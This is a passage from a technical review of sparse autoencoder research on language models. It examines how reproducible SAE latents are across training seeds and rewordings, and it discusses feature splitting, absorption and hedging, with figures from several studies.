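Stable and unstable latents tend to respond to different things. Typical unstable latents fired on the letters "Tor" or "wr" at the start of a word, while typical stable ones fired on the phrase "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose, on reflexive pronouns, or on words to do with peace and calmness. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% for unstable latents and 32.0% for stable ones. These percentages leave out latents with poor explanations, so they describe only the latents that a person could hope to name. Given only the explanations of 100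 latents, GPT-5 correctly sorted 88 of them into stable and unstable.

### How much do the unstable latents matter?

If the unstable latents did nothing, one could delete them and count the rest. Gerasimov and colleagues tested their importance by masking, which means setting the strengths of chosen latents to zero and leaving the others alone. They measured the damage to the reconstruction by the drop in explained variance,

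$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|_2^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. An SAE that reconstructs everything perfectly has an explained variance of 1, and one that always outputs the average has 0. They then put the damaged reconstruction back into GPT-2 in place of the real activation and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token.

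Stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so masking equal numbers would make the stable ones look more important just because they fire more often. The researchers therefore masked four unstable latents for every stable one, choosing both at random and repeating each draw ten times. Four average unstable latents fire about 1.6 times as often in total as one average stable latent, so this more than corrects for the difference. Masking the stable latents still did far more damage on both measures.

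This is good evidence that most of what the SAE contributes to reconstruction and prediction comes from latents that other runs would also find, but weaker evidence that the unstable latents are dispensable. The test adjusts for how often latents fire but not for how strongly, and strong activations are more common among stable latents. Both measures are also averages over all tokens, so a latent that fires only on words beginning with "Tor" can't change them much, even if it matters a lot for those words. A small average effect is therefore a poor reason to leave a latent out of a count.

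### The type of autoencoder and the length of training

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment with other autoencoder designs, keeping the layer and width the same. BatchTopK sets the number of active latents for a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more than others. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several levels of sparsity.

| Type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
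|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The ReLU rows agree with the earlier reports of stable SAEs. Their explained variance is lower, however, and Gerasimov and colleagues see a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. The trade-off appears when ReLU and TopK are compared at about the same number of active latents. But poorer reconstruction isn't the whole reason for greater stability, because the choice of design affects stability even when reconstructions are about equally good. The denser ReLU SAE and the sparsest TopK SAE have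 almost the same explained variance, 0.856 and 0.862, but the ReLU one has a ninth as many unstable latents. JumpReLU with 93 active latents explains exactly as much variance as TopK with 80 and has a third as many unstable latents.

These figures all depend on the cosine threshold of 0.7. At a higher threshold, fewer latents count as stable and more count as unstable in every design, but the ranking doesn't change. ReLU is the most stable, followed by JumpReLU, then TopK and BatchTopK, which are nearly identical.

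To test whether longer training would make every run settle on the same dictionary, Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training of the main TopK SAEs from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell early on and then levelled off at about 8%. Going from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens removed less than a fifth of the unstable latents. The share of stable latents was still rising at the end, but more and more slowly. Longer training moves some latents out of the middle group, but it seems to leave others that are missing from nearly every new run.

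### A network that has learned nothing

An SAE might also find the same latents each time for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned, such as the statistics of the text or the shared order of the training data. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by running the same procedure on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Across a wide range of cosine thresholds, the share of stable latents fell sharply and most latents were unstable. A language model could still write high-scoring explanations for many of the random network's latents.

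This result makes stability more informative than a readable label, because stable latents are common only when the network has had some training, whereas even a latent from an untrained network can have a good explanation. It also means that a shared data order is not enough to make latents match. The control can't establish that every stable latent is a feature of the model, since a latent that merges two features, like Peng and colleagues' "sidewalktree", could also appear in every run.

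### Predicting stability from a single run

Few people can train dozens of SAEs to find out which latents to trust. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for signs of stability within a single SAE. The paper mainly studies Pythia-70M, using TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents trained from three seeds. It calls a latent stable if it has a match in both of the other SAEs, again with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, and unstable if it has a match in neither.

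After a billion tokens, 64.2% of latents were stable with 64 active per token, 55.7% with 128, and only 3.4% with 256. Much of the drop at 256 came from dead latents, which had stopped firing and made up 69% of the dictionary. But leaving them out raises the stable share to only about 16%, so they don't explain the whole drop. Lim and colleagues also tried a threshold tailored to each level of sparsity, and the SAEs with 256 active latents still matched far less often than the others. The model's activations have only 512 dimensions at this point in the model, so an SAE that uses 256 latents at a time is hardly sparse, and there may be many equally good ways for it to reconstruct an activation.

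Longer training greatly increased the share of stable latents at the sparser settings. With 64 active latents, the share rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion, counting only latents that were clearly stable or unstable. With 256, it stayed near zero throughout.

To predict stability, Lim and colleagues gave a simple classifier six statistics about each latent. They were how often it fires, how strongly it fires when active, how much the reconstruction suffers without it, the length of its encoder direction, its encoder bias, and how crowded its surroundings are. Crowding is the average cosine between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE:

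$$c_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j \in N_{10}(i)} \langle d_i, d_j\rangle.$$

They scored the classifier by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one, where chance is 0.5. With 64 active latents, all six statistics together scored 0.869, crowding alone 0.816, and firing frequency alone 0.610. Removing frequency from the six left the score unchanged. This fits what Paulo and Belrose observed. Their rarest latents tended to be missing from every other run, but quite a few unmatched latents fired more often than the ones that all nine runs shared.

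Latents in crowded regions were more likely to be stable. Lim and colleagues had expected the reverse, because they thought every run would be forced to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave more room for choice. A latent in a crowded region also has more chances to match the wrong neighbour above the threshold, so they compared when the matched latents fire. The activations of a stable latent and its match had a median correlation of 0.90, whereas the correlation with the second-best match was no higher than 0.03. Agreement was best in the most crowded regions. They also rotated one of the dictionaries at random, which keeps its crowding intact but destroys any real correspondence. Crowding then predicted the closest matches no better than chance. These checks make it unlikely that accidental matches alone explain the effect of crowding, though they don't show that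 matched latents have the same effect on the model.

A classifier fitted to Pythia-70M worked almost as well on Pythia-160M as one fitted to that model directly, scoring 0.846 against 0.852. It also carried over to GPT-2, scoring 0.772 against 0.823, but only with statistics rescaled for GPT-2. Without rescaling, it scored 0.414, worse than guessing. Transfer between training lengths was also poor. A classifier fitted to an SAE trained on 50 million tokens scored only 0.697 on the same kind of SAE trained on a billion.

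The classifier could save a lot of computing for someone deciding which latents in an existing SAE are worth studying, but it is less useful for counting concepts. It was trained only on clear cases, which excluded latents that matched in only one of the other two SAEs and latents that fired too rarely to measure. On Pythia-160M, these two groups made up about a fifth of the dictionary, and anyone making a complete list of concepts would have to decide how to treat them.

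### Changing the training data

Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each trained all their SAEs on the same data in the same order, which probably makes the latents easier to match than in fully independent runs. Lim and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the high similarity they found, an average best-match cosine of 0.79 on Pythia-70M, and they list data order as a question for further work.

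The most direct test of resampling would start two SAEs from the same weights and train them on separate, equally large samples from the same source. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, did something close to this. They trained SAEs on random portions of a stream of activations and compared each one with a reference SAE that used all 500 million. They applied Paulo and Belrose's matching rule, which tests both the encoder and the decoder directions. For the language model Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that matched the reference was as follows:

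| Activations used | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The SAEs trained on less data partly resembled the reference. At 5 million activations, the encoder and decoder of the BatchTopK SAE already gave the same partner for 66.6% of latents, but the average decoder cosine between partners was only 0.454. Most latents had roughly the right counterpart but did not point in the same direction. Reconstruction was already close to that of the reference. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct a model's activations about equally well while having few latents in common, so a good reconstruction score does not guarantee a reproducible list of latents.

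It is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the data itself. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each selected activation only once. These statements are hard to reconcile, because with batches of 2,048, 5 million activations are enough for about 2,400 steps and 500 million for about 244,000. If the SAEs trained on fewer activations took fewer steps, their low overlap may mean that training had not finished.

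The two SAEs may also have started from the same weights. Ghosh and colleagues print three matched pairs as examples, and in two of them the latent has the same number in both SAEs. That would be very unlikely in dictionaries with thousands of latents if the starting weights were different. If they were the same, the comparison isolates the effect of the data well, but the matching percentages would probably have been lower with different seeds.

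The way training data is selected also affects what an SAE learns. Besides random selection, Ghosh and colleagues tried farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the activation most unlike those already chosen. This favours unusually long activation vectors. In the 5-million sample from Gemma, the vectors were 29% longer on average than in the full stream. SAEs trained on these samples reconstructed the original activations less well, but their latents received better automatic explanations in 79% of comparisons. Neither result measures whether the same latents reappear. They do show that a large, varied sample can still bias the dictionary, so a test of resampling needs samples that represent the same population. Peng and colleagues' SAEs don't meet this requirement because they were trained on different bodies of text.

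### An autoencoder with fifteen latents

The highest figure comes from a very different kind of SAE. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) wanted a short list of the steps a model takes when it reasons, such as stating an intermediate result or applying a known formula. They averaged the activations over each sentence of the model's reasoning and trained a TopK SAE with only 15 latents, three of which could be active on a sentence. The model was Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, which had been trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems step by step.

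Venhoff and colleagues trained this SAE from five seeds and matched the latents one to one, with the usual cosine similarity threshold of 0.7. Across the ten pairs of runs, an average of 14 of the 15 latents (93.3%) matched. The worst pair shared 12, and three pairs shared all 15. The average cosine similarity was 0.886. The team attributes this agreement to the small dictionary, citing Paulo and Belrose's finding that smaller dictionaries agree more across seeds.

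The 93% matching rate may partly reflect how similar all 15 directions are to one another. Venhoff and colleagues found that the cosines between latents within a single SAE were consistently close to 1 across their configurations, and they dropped the measure because it didn't separate good sets of categories from bad ones. If the same was true of the SAE in the stability test, a latent would easily pass the 0.7 threshold with many partners besides the right one. Averaging over sentences might make the latents this similar if all the averages share a large common component. A simple check would be to report the cosines between latents that the matching did not pair up.

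A small dictionary doesn't guarantee agreement. Suvorikova and colleagues trained 64-latent SAEs on TinyStories-1M, and these shared about 1% of their latents at the same threshold. Each token activated 16 latents, a quarter of the dictionary, compared with a fifth for Venhoff and colleagues, so the fraction in use doesn't obviously explain the gap either. The models and the data were very different, and Venhoff and colleagues used whole sentences, which may have removed much of the word-level detail that unstable latents tend to respond to.

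### Which differences explain the spread?

The figures vary partly because they count different things. In the main GPT-2 experiment, 75% and 52% describe the same SAEs. On average, 75% of latents match in any one other run, which is the measure comparable to Paulo and Belrose's 42% and 30%, while 52% match in at least 95% of runs. Lim and colleagues' 64% falls between these two definitions because they required a match in both of two other runs. A latent with an 80% chance of reappearing in each run would pass their test 64% of the time but fall well short of Gerasimov and colleagues' 95% threshold for stability.

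The sparsity rule and the length of training both affect stability, and the evidence for this is fairly consistent. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all found that TopK SAEs become less stable when more latents are active, and that longer training improves stability. Several independent experiments also found that SAEs using ReLU with an L1 penalty are more stable than those using TopK or BatchTopK.

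But these factors don't account for everything. Gerasimov and colleagues, like Paulo and Belrose, trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, which perhaps allows the closest comparison. At layer 7, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 56.9% of latents were stable, meaning that each matched in at least 95% of runs. The average overlap between two runs must therefore be at least 54%, compared with Paulo and Belrose's 42%. Training length would have favoured a higher overlap for Paulo and Belrose, who used 8 billion tokens, while the other study typically used 1 billion. Part of the gap may come from Paulo and Belrose's stricter matching rule, which takes the encoder into account. They also trained on the output of a feed-forward network, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues used the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Applying both rules to one set of SAEs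 would show how much the rule contributes.

Stability doesn't follow a clear pattern with the size of the language model. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger models, and the least in Llama 3 8B. But Gerasimov and colleagues found that, among their TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, the most stable came from Gemma-2 2B, the largest model they tried. At layer 18 of that model, 68.1% of latents were stable and only 0.5% were unstable. In GPT-2, the unstable share fell from 21.9% at layer 4 to 3.1% at layer 10, so the choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of model.

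The effect of width is even harder to interpret. Paulo and Belrose found that wider SAEs agree less, and Gemma-2 2B mostly follows this pattern. In GPT-2, however, going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents cut the unstable share at layer 4 from 21.9% to 8.8% and made little difference to the stable share at layer 7. In Pythia-160M, the same increase lowered the unstable share at layer 4 from 13.6% to 4.9% but raised it at layer 7 from 6.2% to 46.8%. Many dead latents could cause such a jump, as they partly did in Lim and colleagues' densest SAEs, so counting them would be the obvious first check.

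## Do the same latents fire when the text is reworded or slightly changed?

Rewording a text leaves the dictionary unchanged, so we only need to check whether each latent still fires. In the tests so far, the strongest latents on a text nearly always still fire after rewording, but a quarter to a half of all the active latents often do not.

### Measuring the overlap of two active sets

The usual measure is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

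$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Suppose five latents fire on a sentence and four on a reworded version of it, with these strengths:

| Latent | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reworded | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Three latents appear in both sets and six in at least one, so the Jaccard similarity is 0.5. Some researchers report the share of the original latents that stay on, which is 60% here, or the share that switch off, which is 40%. All of these measures ignore how strongly each latent fires. The cosine between the two rows of strengths is 0.985, so the SAE's overall description of the sentence has hardly changed. Reconstruction is barely affected when weak latents switch on or off, but a list of the concepts in a sentence counts weak and strong latents equally.

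### Replacing one word with a synonym

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. They then measured what share of the $k$ most active latents stayed the same, choosing $k$ to match the number that fire on a comparison text. The share ranged from 73% for a small SAE on Gemma 2 2B to 66% for a large one on Llama 3 8B, so replacing one word with a synonym changed about 30% of the most active latents. If two sets of equal size share 70% of their latents, their Jaccard similarity is 0.54.

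Li and colleagues also picked five latents per text and checked whether swapping in a synonym switched any of them on or off. It never did in any of the five SAEs.

The five single latents didn't change, while the group lost almost a third of its members. This is weak evidence that single latents are steadier than groups, because the five were not typical. The researchers tested for switching off with the most active latents, which need the largest drop to switch off, and for switching on with the least active ones, some of which may be dead. The overlap figure averages over all the top latents, including the weak ones, so if 30% of them drop out, the average member has a 30% chance of dropping out.

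The result still counts against the simple claim, because grouping latents into an active set doesn't make them steadier. The set changes whenever any member does. If a set had 50 latents and each stayed on 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 50 would stay on only about 60% of the time. A cluster, by contrast, can be steadier if it counts as active whenever any of its members fires.

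### Paraphrasing the whole text

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested short passages rather than single words. They had GPT-4o rewrite each passage with different words and sentence structure, and checked by hand that the meaning was the same. They compared the latents that a TopK SAE selected for each passage and its paraphrase. Their main SAE, on layer 8 of GPT-2, had 12,288 latents and selected 128 at a time.

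A latent's chance of surviving depended heavily on its margin, the distance between its score and the cut-off for selection. Huang and colleagues sorted the selected latents by margin into eight equal groups:

| Margin group | Share that left the selection |
|---|---|
| 1 (closest to the cut-off) | 94.1% |
| 2 | 89.6% |
| 3 | 83.0% |
| 4 | 67.7% |
| 5 | 44.7% |
| 6 | 20.3% |
| 7 | 8.0% |
| 8 (farthest from the cut-off) | 0.6% |

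This fits the synonym test, where the most active latents never switched off. On average across the eight groups, a paraphrase replaced 51% of the selected latents, which corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of about 0.32. Listing the latents for two wordings of the same message would therefore give about 193 distinct latents, compared with 128 for one wording.

These figures may not carry over to ordinary use of an SAE. The groups add up to almost exactly 128 latents per pair of texts, so they seem to include selected latents with scores of zero or below, which never fired. The researchers also gave the SAE the average of the activations of all tokens in a passage, although it had trained on single tokens. In one control, latents that fired on a passage, and on at most 5% of activations in general, also fired on 69% of that passage's paraphrases and 45% of paraphrases of other passages. Averaging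 apparently makes these latents much less selective, and only the 24-point difference can reflect what a particular passage and its paraphrase have in common.

Huang and colleagues were most concerned about rare latents, which they define as firing on 0.5% to 5% of activations. They compared an SAE with 3,072 latents, 32 of them active at a time, with the larger one. Rare latents stayed on 65.0% of the time in the smaller SAE and 58.5% of the time in the larger one. Common latents, which fire on at least half of activations, stayed on at least 95% of the time in both. On a bigger set of 1,712 pairs, rare latents in the larger SAE stayed on only 46.7% of the time.

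Latents of medium frequency lost just as much as rare ones, falling from 68.3% to 61.7%, though Huang and colleagues describe the loss as specific to rare latents. Only 24 latents in the larger SAE counted as common. The averages leave out nearly three quarters of its live latents, which fired even less often than those counted as rare.

### Why TopK has to drop latents

A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ latents with the highest scores, so a latent can switch off even if its own score hasn't changed. Suppose $k = 3$, and on the word "shovel" a latent for tools scores 5, one for gardens scores 3 and one for metal scores 2. If the phrase is changed to "yellow shovel", a latent for colour scores 4 and the other scores stay the same. The top three are now tools, colour and gardens, so the metal latent switches off even though it still scores 2. A JumpReLU SAE with all its thresholds at 1.5 would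 keep all four.

If all the selected latents have positive scores and $r$ new ones enter, exactly $r$ old ones must leave, and the Jaccard similarity becomes

$$J = \frac{k-r}{k+r}.$$

In a TopK autoencoder with $k = 64$, if 16 new latents enter the top 64, they displace 16 others, and the Jaccard similarity between the two sets falls to 0.6. The exchange isn't always one for one in practice, because at large $k$ the last few places often go to latents with negative scores, which output zero. A new latent can take one of those places without switching anything off. BatchTopK usually replaces its ranking with a fixed threshold after training, so it doesn't force this exchange on every input.

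Huang and colleagues found that rare latents were less likely to stay active when the SAE selected more latents. They trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of $k$, the number of latents selected. As $k$ went from 32 to 128, the chance that a rare latent stayed active fell from 64.5% to 49.7%, while changing the width moved it by no more than 2 points. Reconstruction improved as $k$ grew, even though the set of active latents became less stable. They attribute this instability to the cut-off moving further down the ranking, where scores lie closer together. The share of texts with a gap of less than 0.01 between the last selected latent and the first rejected one rose from 10% to 54%.

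A fixed number of active latents can't be the whole explanation, because latents also switch off in SAEs that let the number vary. Huang and colleagues ran their paraphrases through a JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 9B, and 61.8% of the active latents nearest their thresholds switched off, compared with 1.5% of those farthest away. About 24% of all active latents switched off, half the rate for GPT-2. But the language models differ too, and the choice of model clearly matters, since rare latents in Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed on 93% of the time even with a TopK SAE that keeps 128 latents active.

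### New texts of the same kind

A paraphrase preserves a text's meaning but may remove what a latent responds to. A latent for the word "shop" should stop firing when the paraphrase uses "store" instead, and Huang and colleagues accept that this may explain some of their dropouts. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided the problem by starting from the latent. They showed a language model 15 snippets that activate a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of these made the latent fire.

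On Gemma 2 2B, the average was 92–94% for SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 85–87% for those with about a million. Most latents in the test therefore respond reliably to new examples of whatever activates them, but some with very good explanations do not. In one million-latent SAE, 82 of the 1,347 tested latents with very good explanations fired on half the new texts or fewer, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Poor writing by the language model doesn't seem to be the reason. Human judges looked at 62 new texts that had failed to activate such latents and rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the original snippets, compared with 83% for real snippets.

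The averages are probably too favourable to the dictionary as a whole, because Tian and colleagues left out latents that fired too rarely to supply 15 snippets and latents that often stopped firing when the surrounding text was cut short. These exclusions removed 51% of the sampled latents at the smaller width and 79% at the larger.

Tian and colleagues and Huang and colleagues also disagree about what makes latents unreliable. In Tian and colleagues' tests, wider SAEs did worse, and SAEs with more active latents did better. Huang and colleagues found that width made almost no difference and that SAEs with more active latents did worse. Tian and colleagues used much wider SAEs and included latents that fire far less often than those Huang and colleagues call rare. Tian and colleagues' new texts were also meant to contain the trigger, whereas a paraphrase may not. Running both tests on one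 set of SAEs would show which of these differences matters.

### Changing the language

Translation is a more drastic kind of rewording because it can change the script, language and wording at once. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) describes a way to separate these changes by comparing which latents are active at the last token of paired texts. For example, writing the same Serbian text in Cyrillic and Latin letters changes only the script, and comparing Serbian and Russian versions in Cyrillic changes the language while keeping the script the same.

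*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) trained a classifier on SAE latents for each of five languages and listed the 20 latents that mattered most to each classifier. The Jaccard similarity between the lists for two languages was often around 0.06 to 0.26, or roughly two to eight shared latents out of 20. This is only indirect evidence about which latents fire, because two classifiers can rely on different latents even if all of those latents fire in both languages.

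### Adding an adjective

With paraphrases, it is hard to say exactly which latents should survive. The adjective test by Bolik and colleagues has a clearer answer, because the latents for "shovel" should all survive in "yellow shovel" if an active set is a simple bag of features. The researchers built 200 such phrases with up to five adjectives each and ran them through eight language models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Their main measure is the share of the noun's latents that switch off:

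$$R^{(k)} = \frac{|F(t_0) \setminus F(t_k)|}{|F(t_0)|},$$

where $F(t_0)$ is the set of latents active at the noun when it stands alone, $F(t_k)$ is the set active at the noun after $k$ adjectives, and the backslash means "in the first set but not the second". New latents for the adjectives don't count against the noun here, as they would in a Jaccard similarity.

The noun typically lost 20% to 60% of its latents. The first adjective caused most of the loss, and the other four together added roughly 20 percentage points. Losses were larger in deeper layers, where a single adjective switched off about half of the noun's latents. The trends were similar in TopK, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, so TopK's fixed number of active latents can't be the main cause. Bolik and colleagues also doubt that most of the losses come from absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a more general one.

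Adding an adjective also moves the noun later in the sentence, which could cause some of the latents to stop firing on the noun. Counting how many stop firing when the added word is unrelated to the noun would help show how much of the loss comes from position.

### Has the model changed, or only the SAE's description of it?

The encoder is deterministic, so the set of active latents can change only if the model's activation changes. But the SAE can turn a small change in the activation into a large change in the set. If an activation $h$ changes by $\Delta h$, the score of latent $j$ changes by $w_j \cdot \Delta h$, where $w_j$ is the latent's row of encoder weights. A small drop in the score can switch off a latent that was just above its threshold, while a strong latent keeps firing.

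Bolik and colleagues looked for signs of this in the scores of lost latents. For latents in Gemma 3 270M that had fired in an earlier layer, they checked the scores at the noun in the layer where the latents were lost. About 80% of these scores were close to zero, and few were strongly negative. So most of these latents fell short of their thresholds without the noun phrase strongly suppressing them. In Mistral 7B, nearly all of the scores were clearly negative, while in GPT-2 few were either close to zero or clearly negative. GPT-2's SAEs use TopK, so many of its lost latents probably still had clearly positive scores but other latents outranked them.

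A latent may also disappear because the model has already used the information in an earlier layer. To test this, the researchers applied the SAE from the layer where a latent was lost to the activations of earlier layers. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier, usually at the noun itself. The figure was about 40% in Llama 3.1 8B and about 80% in Mistral. Some of the information about the noun was therefore present before the latents stopped firing. However, the test uses an SAE on layers it was not trained on, and it leaves many of the losses unexplained.

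An SAE's sets of active latents can combine correctly when the activations combine by simple addition. Bolik and colleagues trained small ReLU SAEs on artificial activations made from known feature directions. They compared the set of latents active for two features together with the union of the sets for each feature alone. With 10 to 100 features in 50 dimensions, the Jaccard similarity was mostly between 0.8 and 1. The result held in 1,000 dimensions with up to 5,000 features, as long as the SAE was wide enough. It also held for directions taken from a real SAE, although those sets combined less well at intermediate widths.

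If SAEs can do this on artificial data, the losses in language models suggest that the activation for "yellow shovel" is not just the activation for "shovel" with something added. But the SAEs could still be causing the losses. The artificial features occurred independently and always had the same strength, whereas features in real text occur together in regular patterns, which can lead an SAE to merge them.

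Bolik and colleagues also added random mixtures of up to 2,000 decoder directions to the activation for a plain noun. When every direction had a positive weight, some early and middle layers of the Gemma models lost about as many latents as they did with real adjectives. These losses could come from interference, since directions that are not quite at right angles can push each other's scores below the threshold. But interference can't explain all the losses from real adjectives, because those grow with depth and the losses from random mixtures did not. Mixed or negative weights caused little loss in Gemma but a lot in GPT-2, Llama and Mistral.

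The researchers scaled each disturbance to the length of the original activation. Adding a vector of that length at right angles turns an activation by 45 degrees, so none of these results show the effect of slight noise.

Li and colleagues found that text changes chosen to mislead the SAE could replace most of the active set and switch many single latents on or off. On the same altered texts, simple classifiers applied to the model's own activations could still recognise a broad property of the text, such as whether a request was harmful. The share of cases they missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, so the model had evidently kept the general subject. But such a classifier could keep working even if the activation had changed in many other respects, so this check can't show how much of the change in the active set came from the model.

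### Active sets and human categories

Active sets could still reflect which things belong together even if they change with the wording. Bolik and colleagues found that, among 30,000 text snippets, those with similar active sets often shared a subject, such as political conferences. For a stricter test, they used items that people in classic psychology experiments had rated by how typical they are of categories such as birds. They put each item into the sentence "This is a ...", grouped the items by the Jaccard similarity of their active sets, and compared the groups with the human categories on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

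At its best layer, Gemma 3 270M scored 0.38 to 0.46 with active sets, depending on the SAE, and 0.47 with the cosine similarity of the raw activations. The gap was wider in Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 0.30 with active sets and 0.43 with raw activations. In the three largest Gemma models, the best SAE did slightly better than the raw activations, but that compares the best of six SAEs with a single alternative. Active sets therefore contain information about categories, but there is little sign that they are a better way to get it than the raw activations.

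Neither method recovered the finer judgement that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. For most categories, the correlation with human ratings was close to zero. The rankings from active sets agreed much better with rankings from the model's activations at the same layer, so the sets seem to reflect similarity within the model more closely than similarity as people judge it.

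## Why do single latents vary?

Researchers have described several ways in which an SAE's latents can fail to match the model's features one for one. But a mismatched latent isn't necessarily unstable, because the same mismatch may occur in every run. A cause can explain why a latent appears in one run and not in the next only if its effect depends on the random seed.

### Splitting a broad feature into narrow ones

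When a feature splits, the resulting latents usually respond to narrower versions of it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, give the example of "math" splitting into "algebra", "geometry" and so on. In a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B, they also found one latent that fired on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another that fired on those starting with an uppercase "L".

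They detect splits with a simple classifier that can use only a few latents. If adding a second latent makes the classifier noticeably better at recognising tokens that start with L, the two latents probably divide that feature between them. In this SAE, a second latent helped with L but made little difference for N. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs.

One reason to split a latent is better reconstruction. Suppose the directions for lowercase and uppercase L are 40 degrees apart. A single latent halfway between them is 20 degrees from each, so it misses $\sin^2 20^\circ$, or about 12%, of the squared length of either. Two latents, one along each direction, would miss nothing, and still only one would fire at a time. But the number of latents is fixed, so an extra latent for L means one fewer for something else. If splitting L and splitting N would help equally, one run might learn "l",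 "L" and "any N", while another learns "any L", "n" and "N".

That would make the dictionaries differ, but not by much under the usual matching rule. A narrow latent 20 degrees from the broad one has a cosine of 0.94 with it, well above the 0.7 threshold. Li's removal tests on image models also showed few clean splits between runs of equal width. Splitting matters more when the dictionaries have different widths.

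### Absorption of a general latent by a specific one

Absorption can happen when one feature always comes with another. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE with one latent for "starts with S" and another for "short" should activate both on that word. It can activate one fewer latent by adding the S direction to the "short" latent and leaving the S latent off. The reconstruction is just as good, but the S latent now misses "short", which nobody would guess from its label.

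Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features at right angles to each other, each either absent or at strength 1. Feature A was present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty recovered them all. They then made feature B occur only alongside A, still in 5% of inputs. The latent for A no longer fired when B was present, and the decoder direction of B's latent became a mixture of A and B. The other two latents were unaffected.

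Absorption lowers the average L1 penalty. With separate latents, the penalty for A and B is $0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30$. With absorption, A's latent fires on only 20% of inputs. On the 5% with both features, B's latent supplies both directions, which together have length $\sqrt{2}$, so the average penalty is $0.20 + 0.05 \times 1.41 \approx 0.27$. Comparing decoder directions would hardly reveal the problem, because A's latent keeps its direction and B's turns by 45 degrees, which leaves a cosine of 0.71 with the true feature.

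The "short" example comes from a real SAE at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Its main S latent did not fire on "short", but a latent for variants of that word did. To test whether the second latent carried the S feature, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier whose weights give a direction for "starts with S". The "short" latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with that direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Removing the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter. Removing everything except its S component had no significant effect.

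Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. They used only one spelling task. Their measure probably misses many cases because it counts only those where the main latent doesn't fire at all and a single other latent takes its place. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, describes partial absorption as common, with the main latent still firing weakly while others make up the difference.

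In the four-feature example, every run would probably absorb B in the same way, so absorption alone doesn't create differences between seeds. It could when there are more specific features than latents available to represent them. One run might have a latent for "short" and another a latent for "small", so the S latent would fail to fire on "short" in the first run and on "small" in the second.

Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of seed dependence. Absorption gets worse when fewer latents are active and when training lasts longer, but in both cases their SAEs matched more closely across seeds. Only the effect of width fits, since wider SAEs have more absorption and matched less closely. They found no sign of absorption in their own SAEs, although the available test was not designed for the outputs of feed-forward networks.

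### Hedging in a dictionary that is too narrow

Absorption needs a latent for each of the two features. When an SAE has room for only one, a different error can occur. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied this error in *Feature Hedging*, using single-latent SAEs and two artificial features at right angles. Feature A appeared alone in 20% of inputs and together with feature B in another 5%. B never appeared without A.

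Ideally, the single latent would point exactly along A. But suppose it turns by an angle $\theta$ towards B and always fires at the best strength for that direction. Ignoring biases, the average squared error is

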